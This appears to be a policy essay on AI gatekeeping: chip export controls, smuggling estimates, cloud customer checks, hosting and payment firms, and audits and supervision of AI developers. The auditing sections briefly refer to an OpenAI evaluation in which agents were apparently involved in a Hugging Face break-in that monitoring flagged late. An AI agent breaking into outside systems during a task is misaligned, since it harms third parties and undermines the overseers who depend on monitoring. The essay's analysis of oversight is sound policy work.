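Suppliers to a secret AI project might report it voluntarily, but the law can also require them to. A government can order a chip maker not to sell to certain buyers, or a cloud company to check who is renting its machines. A supplier is a chokepoint if many developers need it and few firms could replace it. The law turns such a supplier into a gatekeeper by making it responsible for refusing to serve wrongdoers or for reporting them.

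In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should penalise people who might be able to prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor gain most from it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An accountant can stop a share sale by refusing to sign false accounts, because investors want to see the signature.

Kraakman thought that gatekeeping was likely to work only under four conditions:

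- Penalties on the wrongdoers themselves fail to deter serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can stop the wrongdoer reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to do this at a reasonable cost.

Dispersed AI development often meets the first condition, since fines and lawsuits do little to deter developers who are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on the supplier.

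### How an AI chip is made

A designer such as Nvidia plans the circuits using specialised software, most of which comes from three Western companies. TSMC prints them with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The most advanced machines reflect extreme ultraviolet light off a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. TSMC also uses tools from companies such as Japan's Tokyo Electron. It packages the finished chips with high-bandwidth memory.

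The result, mounted on a circuit board, is an accelerator, which is what people usually mean by an AI chip. Other companies build accelerators into servers, and dealers sell many of these servers to data centres.

A government has only a few firms to deal with until the servers leave the factory, and a great many afterwards. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is very hard to smuggle because it is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. A server with eight H100s is worth around $250,000, but it fits on a pallet and works just as well after being resold several times.

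### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the aim was to limit exports that would help China modernise its military and carry out surveillance. The bureau's rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow them in Taiwan.

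Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and news investigations and found evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, the paper's median estimate of the true total was higher, at 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

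Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of China's AI computing power at the median estimate, about a fifth at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top.

Other evidence also suggests a large trade but is no more exact. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) reported that a search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable, and sellers have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

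Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though two countries' records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

The controls have still had some effect. On the median estimate, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone was using. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, but they had the money to buy more.

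Nvidia is a good gatekeeper at the first sale by Kraakman's test, but a poor one afterwards. It can refuse a buyer, and no other company sells an equal product in such quantities. But it profits from every sale, including sales to dealers who intend to resell the servers, and until recently it had little ability to track the servers after selling them.

### Sales to China in 2026

The American government has also changed which chips it tries to keep out of China. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which has about the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would deny licences for such chips with a case-by-case review.

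The Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to sales of NVIDIA's H200 chips. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States. The buyer had to screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant had to list any remote users from China and several other countries. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* casts doubt on whether the bureau has the staff, or the legal power inside China, to enforce these terms.

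Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon describes as Chinese military companies.

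Few of these chips seem to have arrived. None had shipped by May. A Commerce official said in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said that it has stopped sending H200s to China. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have increased China's computing power by almost half, adding more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled in over several years. A government that can block chip sales may still choose to allow them.

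### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to act against a suspicious buyer. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, making it Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

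American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything under American export control, and officials will normally refuse it.

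Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba owns one of the other six companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Alibaba told reporters that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would contest the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

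Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the listing has no effect because the department left out the provision that would have applied it to chips made abroad, as nearly all Nvidia's best chips are (HeadTopics, *US-Sanktionen*, 2026). However, a separate rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and may well cover the same shipments.

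Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government blacklisted it, but only after officials had asked for its records. Little more than a sign of outside scrutiny may be enough to make a gatekeeper with weak incentives cut off a customer.

### Chip measures before Congress

Three bills would tighten the controls at different points in the supply chain. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that year's defence bill, but it had passed one every year for half a century, so the three bills were likely to become law.

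| Bill | What it covers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Match Act | Chip-making tools | Negotiate with allies, then apply American limits to foreign toolmakers; require permission to service restricted machines |
| AI Overwatch Act | Sale and rental of chips | Block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
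| Chip Security Act | Chips after export | Require a way to track their location or keep an inventory |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the AI Overwatch Act with a permanent ban, while the original bill would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences.

The Chip Security Act addresses the main weakness of the existing controls, which is that nobody tracks the chips after the first sale. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A few days before the bills cleared committee, however, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. This suggests that tracking is feasible, but the software will help most with customers who want to comply, since a smuggler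 could take the chips offline.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

A developer that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 were available to rent. Cloud companies are better placed than chip makers to control how chips are used, because they keep the machines and can cut a customer off within minutes, but they first have to know who the customer is.

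Banks have long had to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar rules for American cloud companies with foreign customers. Companies would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account.

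The cloud company would also have had to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer's business with it could lead to the training of a large AI model capable of helping with malicious hacking. This is much harder than recording a customer's name, because the company has to judge what a model may be able to do before anyone has trained it.

The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rested on a 2021 order. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without some kind of customer check, the government can't know how Chinese companies use American computing power or get around existing rules.

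Identity checks have limits even when companies carry them out honestly. A buyer can register a new company in Singapore with a local director and bank account. The documents would all be genuine, but the cloud company would still have to find out who owned the firm and whom it was working for.

A cloud provider can't see everything its customers do. Billing records and activity patterns may reveal a large training run, but the provider normally doesn't read customers' code or data because of its contracts and because customers would leave if it did. Some recent chips can also use encryption to hide data from the machine's owner while processing it.

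A cloud company might see that someone had used a thousand chips for two months without knowing whether the model was meant to answer customers' complaints or to design proteins. A company that sells access to its own model can see more, because the questions and answers pass through its servers. It can close the account of a user who keeps asking how to break into hospital computers. A user who runs downloaded weights on rented chips avoids that check.

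### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting chips became important for Chinese developers because the law on it was unclear. An American rule of October 2023 required companies to get a licence to export advanced chips "for" a firm headquartered in China, even when the chips were going to another country. The rule did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and rented them to the Chinese firm. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

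The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers such rentals to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides these companies with more than a certain amount of computing power. If a data centre already has the chips and later starts renting them out in this way, its operator needs the licence.

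The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit is therefore:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

At full speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, and in practice they would take longer. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips to train a fairly large model slowly, but not enough to keep up with the leading developers.

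The rule adds together the chips in data centres that share work over a network, so a developer cannot stay below the limit by splitting its chips among them. A developer could still stay below it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says it is unclear whether a data centre must add together the chips it rents to separate Chinese customers.

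The rule also discourages suppliers from avoiding questions about how their products will be used. Normally, a supplier is safer if it doesn't ask too much, because it can't be guilty of knowing something it never found out. Under the new rule, a supplier must get enough information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the supplier has a reason not to sell, because the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before the sale.

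The checks can extend several steps down the supply chain. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents chips to a Japanese software firm, which uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai. Under the rule, this counts as supplying the company in Shanghai. The chip supplier has to ask the data centre about its customers, and the data centre may have to ask the software firm the same question. The data centre and the software firm may each be reluctant to give a business partner a list of clients.

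Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. The bureau also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered these rentals, which would make many past contracts illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable.

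All this works through control of the chips, since the rule requires a licence to move a chip or change its use, but not to rent it. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

The rule is too new to judge. It should work best against large Chinese companies that rent openly, because they need thousands of chips and few data centres can supply that many. It will do little to stop a criminal who rents eight chips with a stolen credit card, and a government would have to set the limit very low to change that.

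### Hosting sites and payment firms

Someone who wants to misuse an existing model may not need a large cluster or a cloud provider. But they may still get the model from a hosting site, which may depend on a payment firm.

Civitai is a site where people share image models and small add-on files that adjust a model to draw a particular style, character or person. Many users made add-ons of real women, mostly celebrities, and used them to generate sexual images without the women's consent. Civitai had rules against such images, but anyone could download an add-on and use it on their own computer.

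In the spring of 2025, payment companies pressured Civitai over sexual content. The site tightened its rules in April, but its card processor cut it off in May. That same month, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, citing its payment partners' demands and new laws.

The ban removed thousands of files from the best-known place to find them, and people who knew little about the technology would have had more trouble finding replacements. But users had copied many files before they disappeared. In July 2025 the technology news site 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, often under names that didn't identify the person depicted.

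Civitai's case meets some of Kraakman's conditions better than others. Direct penalties had failed because most of the people making the files were anonymous. The site had some reason not to act, since popular files attracted visitors. Card companies could change its behaviour within weeks and at almost no cost to themselves. But neither they nor Civitai could reliably stop the wrongdoers, because another site would store the same files for free, leaving no user payments to block.

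A hosting site can recognise a model whose only purpose is to imitate a named actress. A general language model fine-tuned to help with hacking would be far harder to identify, because the file might look like thousands of others and the uploader could describe it as a research tool. The site would have to test every upload and often judge whether a dangerous ability also had a legitimate use.

Control through hosting and payment therefore works better on commercial services, such as the fake-nude websites that San Francisco sued, than on free files. A payment firm can make such a website much less profitable, but it cannot stop a person from passing a model to a friend on a memory stick.

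### Errors and the power to refuse

A gatekeeper pays for serving the wrong customer but usually pays little for refusing the right one. Suppose a cloud company makes a profit m from a customer, faces a penalty F if the customer turns out to be a wrongdoer, and puts the probability of this at p. It refuses the customer when:

p × F > m

If a company makes $100,000 in profit from a customer and faces a $50 million penalty for serving an offender, it will refuse anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of being one. If it knew that one of 400 similar customers was an offender, but not which one, it would refuse all 400 without considering the losses to the other 399. A lower penalty would reduce wrongful refusals but let more offenders through.

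Governments can reduce this problem by protecting a gatekeeper that carries out specified checks, even if an offender gets past them. They can also give rejected customers a right to reasons and an appeal, which private companies often don't offer. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, because payment companies had objected to some of the content. This included legal games, whose developers had no court to complain to.

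Broad government rules can also affect people they aren't aimed at. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule makes chip factories treat many advanced chips as restricted unless the designer has a recognised status. The rule mainly targets China, but designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify for one of the two statuses, so those without the other face immediate disruption. Anthropic likewise cut off American users of two Claude models to comply with an order about foreigners.

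Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how the law increasingly makes large firms police their business partners, by writing inspection rights into contracts and punishing partners who break the rules. This gives regulators with small budgets a useful tool, but Van Loo warns that a badly designed scheme would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The same worry applies to Nvidia's tracking software, which can give the company information about its customers' data centres that those customers' competitors would like to have. It also applies to card companies, which can decide what a website may publish without having to defend the decision in public.

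### The incentive to build a separate supply

Excluded countries have a strong reason to make their own chips, and stricter controls strengthen it. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that Beijing had denounced the three chip measures pending in Congress. If China succeeded in making its own chips, American officials would lose the chokepoint, and they would have no sales records, location software or influence over data centres that used Chinese chips.

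Supporters of selling the H200 argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and deprive Huawei of customers. Opponents reply that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, far fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips. China also didn't mass-produce high-bandwidth memory and couldn't buy ASML's best machines.

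Controls on chipmaking tools are more likely to last than controls on finished chips because they are harder to evade and they slow the development of the substitutes that chip controls encourage. But they depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments as well as the American one, and Chinese companies are working on their own machines. Selling advanced chips now would give away a considerable advantage if those companies needed ten years to catch up. If they needed only three, strict controls would gain much less time, and the United States would have lost customers whose purchases it could at least see.

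## Auditing developers

Export controls and customer checks affect who can get chips, but they give a government very little information about what a developer does with chips it has bought or rented legally. One way to find out is an audit, in which somebody outside the company examines its models, safety work or records against a standard and reports the result. Governments like audits partly because private firms can do most of the work, so the state needs fewer experts of its own. But private auditors need to keep their customers, and much of the evidence on audits concerns how this affects their reports.

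### The parts of an audit

In most industries, a company chooses its own auditor and pays for the audit. Even an honest auditor works within limits that the company has agreed to. For example, the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in covered only the week that OpenAI asked about. A regulator could instead assign the auditor, or collect money from all the companies and pay every auditor a fixed fee.

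The auditor also needs a standard. A legal limit on sulphur dioxide emissions from a chimney is easy to apply, because two competent people with the same equipment should get nearly the same reading. But two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a developer manages catastrophic risks adequately. Checking whether the developer has followed its own published safety policy is simpler, but then a developer can pass by promising very little.

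The auditor's access matters at least as much. An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can question it as any customer could. An auditor who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to see what it would do for someone who had removed its safeguards. Neither kind of access reveals what the developer's staff knew. An auditor could have learned of OpenAI's monitoring alert of 27 June, and of the decision to let the evaluation continue, only from internal records or interviews.

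How often the auditor comes depends on how fast things can go wrong. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the agents' first note and the security team's alert. If a problem of that length can begin at any time, and audits take place at regular intervals, the chance that an audit falls within it is:

68 / (days between audits)

An annual audit would have a 19% chance of falling within the 68 days, and a quarterly audit about a 75% chance. A monthly audit would always fall within them, though the auditor would still have to notice the problem.

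Finally, a bad report must have consequences, or the company has little reason to care about it. The law might require the company to publish the report, fix the fault, pay a fine or withdraw the model. But harsher consequences also give companies more reason to look for a lenient auditor, so heavy penalties are risky if companies can choose their own auditors.

### Auditing the company instead of the model

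A developer may change a model the week after an auditor certifies it, just as it may after an authority approves it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose to avoid this problem by regulating large developers as companies. They would keep rules about models and uses but give them a smaller role.

Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration. A covered developer would have duties concerning everything it does that might be dangerous, including how it trains, tests, stores and uses its models.

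If a developer has to report each new model, somebody must decide when a model is new, which is as hard as deciding which changes need a fresh approval. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, the developer would instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its systems. It would also report sooner if it made a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a serious risk. Lawyers would not need to settle whether the result was an update, a new model or a new way of using an old one.

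Some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from a model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method through poor security, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent both. A model that is fairly safe by itself can also be dangerous in combination with another. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. An auditor who examined them separately might pass both, but somebody who could use them together would have the agent's skill and the other model's knowledge.

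They also think a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would discourage testing, since developers could avoid regulation by not looking for those capabilities. A trigger based on spending doesn't create that incentive.

A manufacturer's mistake doesn't usually make pills it has already shipped more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators therefore mostly approve drugs one by one but supervise banks as institutions. An AI company that runs a system for hundreds of millions of people and keeps altering it is more like the bank.

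This is a good reason to audit companies, but the spending trigger is harder to apply than it looks. A developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. A large technology company would also have to separate its spending on general-purpose AI research from its other research spending, and its accountants would have some freedom in how they did so. That freedom matters much more for a company that spends about $1 billion than for one that spends $20 billion.

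Good procedures also don't guarantee a safe model. An auditor might confirm that a developer followed every procedure and still miss a capability that nobody had tested for, so company audits need to include some tests of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but leave open how strict the duties should be. They describe a range from regular disclosure, through a chief risk officer or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. They suspect they would disagree with each other about which point on that range is right.

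### Supervisors like bank examiners

Some proposals go beyond periodic audits and would give each large developer its own team of government supervisors. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that draws on work by the legal scholar Peter Wills, explains how this works in banking. Supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports from large banks. They mainly check whether the bank has sound ways of managing risk, and look at the underlying data when a question is important or an answer seems doubtful.

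An AI supervisor might start by reviewing a developer's testing procedures and then try to reproduce a surprising result. It might also read the logs of internal monitoring systems and the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. At OpenAI, a supervisor who saw the alert of 27 June could have asked why the evaluation was still running, but might have missed the alert's importance, as OpenAI's own staff did.

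Wills would let supervisors prohibit, delay, modify or undo the deployment of a model. Without some power of this kind, they could only watch.

The cost is manageable if there are few developers. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At the same rate, a dozen AI developers would need between 180 and 240 supervisors. Financial regulators usually charge the companies they supervise for this, so taxpayers need not pay. Five hundred developers would need between 7,500 and 10,000 supervisors, and far fewer people than that understand the subject well enough.

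Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to see things its way, or hope for a much better-paid job there. Because they promise to keep what they learn confidential, outsiders can't easily tell if they have become too lenient. The essay lists remedies from banking, such as moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Supervisors also depend on the company to select and organise information, since no team of 20 could read everything that a company of thousands produces.

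Banking is only a partly encouraging example. Tarullo (2026) recalls that the American bank failures of March 2023 caused enough fear of contagion for the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer to take extraordinary measures over a single weekend. Two months later, a congressional hearing on the failures was titled "A Failure of Supervision". Bank supervisors had more legal power, more staff and far more experience than an AI supervisor would have at first. They also had agreed ways to measure how much money a bank could lose, while there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

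The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) raises a different objection in *Regulating AI Development*, where he argues that supervision works on banks because they can't leave. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, and the government controls all three. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work among several countries or publish its models. And no national supervisor has authority over the thousands of people elsewhere who build AI systems from published methods and rented computers.

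Koonin is right about those thousands of people, but he probably overstates how easily a leading developer could leave. It would need American permission to take its chips abroad, and building new data centres would take years. Its staff, customers and investors are also largely American. A company that relies on selling access to its models would lose most of its revenue if it gave them away. Still, publishing the weights is a way to escape that banks don't have, and a company about to fail might have little to lose by it.

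Koonin sees "genuine merit" in the idea domestically. He would require leading developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents, and to show them to a government body in confidence. He warns that such requirements can turn into paperwork for its own sake. His main condition is that nobody mistake knowledge of what American companies are doing for control over AI development worldwide.

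### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should appoint an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private firm to do the audit, and the report went to both the plant and the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

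Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a plant could often buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

With the regulator's help, they ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of the plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

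- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

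For comparison, the researchers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely showed a reading within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were only just below the limit, presumably because a very low reading would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, such false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a reduction of about 80%.

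Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, in which the plant could no longer choose them or set their pay. So the improvement came from the same auditors behaving differently, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants improved most. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

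Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but it doesn't come from the random assignment. They think the changes depend on one another. For instance, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor hired by plants would still want a reputation for leniency even if they feared a repeat visit.

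A dozen large AI developers could adopt most of this. They could pay into a fund, a regulator could assign the auditors, and a government institute such as AISI or CAISI could repeat a fifth of the tests. If the institute picked each test at random and independently, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of repeating at least one of five results that an auditor had invented.

Random assignment of auditors would be harder in AI. Forty-two audit firms worked on the Gujarat plants in the first year, but probably far fewer organisations can test a leading AI model, and many of their staff have worked for a developer or would like to. Repeated tests are also less decisive when there is no agreed measurement. If one team finds a model dangerous and another doesn't, one of them may be dishonest, or one may have thought of a better question.

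Another weakness of the Gujarat system would carry over to AI. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly that day. A developer that knew when an audit was coming could likewise give the auditor a more cautious version of the model than its own staff used.

The experiment is less encouraging about small developers, because the new system did not get more plants to submit audits. About 70% of the plants in it did so each year, against 74% of the others in the first year and 64% in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the plants that didn't submit had closed, and some said that the rule didn't apply to them. Others apparently took the risk of not submitting, even though the regulator knew where the factories were and could have their water and electricity cut off. A regulator would have much less power over somebody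 who fine-tunes models at home.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when each company decides for itself whether it needs an audit. Since July 2023, the law has applied to software that scores or ranks applicants for jobs and promotions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer using such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the result on its website and notify candidates.

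The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 60% of the men and 45% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 45 / 60, or 0.75. American employment lawyers usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law only requires the employer to publish the ratio, and doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

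Nobody can tell how many employers broke the law, although these figures look bad. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. If half of the 391 employers had used a tool in one of these ways, about 9% of them would have complied. If only 20 had, the figure would be 90%. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, because the researchers could count the employers that complied but not those required to.

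Employers also had a reason not to publish audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. A published audit with a bad ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case worth much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may be fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

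The law also put the duty on people who often couldn't carry it out well. Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor. The city has authority over employers in New York but not over vendors elsewhere, and employers and their auditors usually lacked direct access to the vendor's software and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

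The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, but candidates seldom know that software has scored them, and *Null Compliance* found no sign that anyone had complained. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's work. According to his newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced, the department handled complaints badly and had trouble recognising violations, particularly when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit.

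AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a web page about the audit market, gives figures from the review. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. If all of these were real, the department was detecting about 6% of violations even among companies it had chosen to examine. It has since promised to look for violations more actively.

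A law covering a dozen AI developers could avoid most of these faults. A spending threshold would leave a company much less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, and a regulator overseeing only twelve companies would notice a missing report. Unlike the New York employers, the developers also hold the weights and records that an auditor needs.

The New York law is a much closer guide to what would happen with thousands of small developers or users. They would have to work out whether the rules covered them, and most would lack the knowledge and access to commission a useful audit. An official who found no report on a website wouldn't know whether one was due. There might also be too few auditors. AI Audits USA reports that three firms produced more than half of the audits published under the New York law, even though few were published.

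### Laws, bills and promises in 2026

Much of what American developers agreed to in 2026 was voluntary. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could see more than one who visits once a year, and would not have to wait for the company to announce an incident. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, and if it chooses and pays the evaluators itself, they will have the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had before the experiment.

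On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it has no legal force, so it does not legally prevent a signatory from continuing to sell a model after a terrible audit.

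Several proposals would set up a permanent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. An article in Lawfare, whose author had proposed an AI version in April 2026, describes how quickly the idea spread. Google adopted it in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body supervised by the federal government, and said he wanted it running before the end of the year.

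Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped draft a plan for something similar, an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Developers had complained that the government improvised when it delayed their models that summer, and a permanent body would at least give them a set procedure.

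An industry fund would fix only part of the payment problem. No developer would pay its own auditor directly, but the fund could still depend on a few large members. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. That would be harder for a body with a dozen members, a few of which provided most of its funding. Its independence would therefore depend heavily on whether the government or the members chose its leaders and set its fees.

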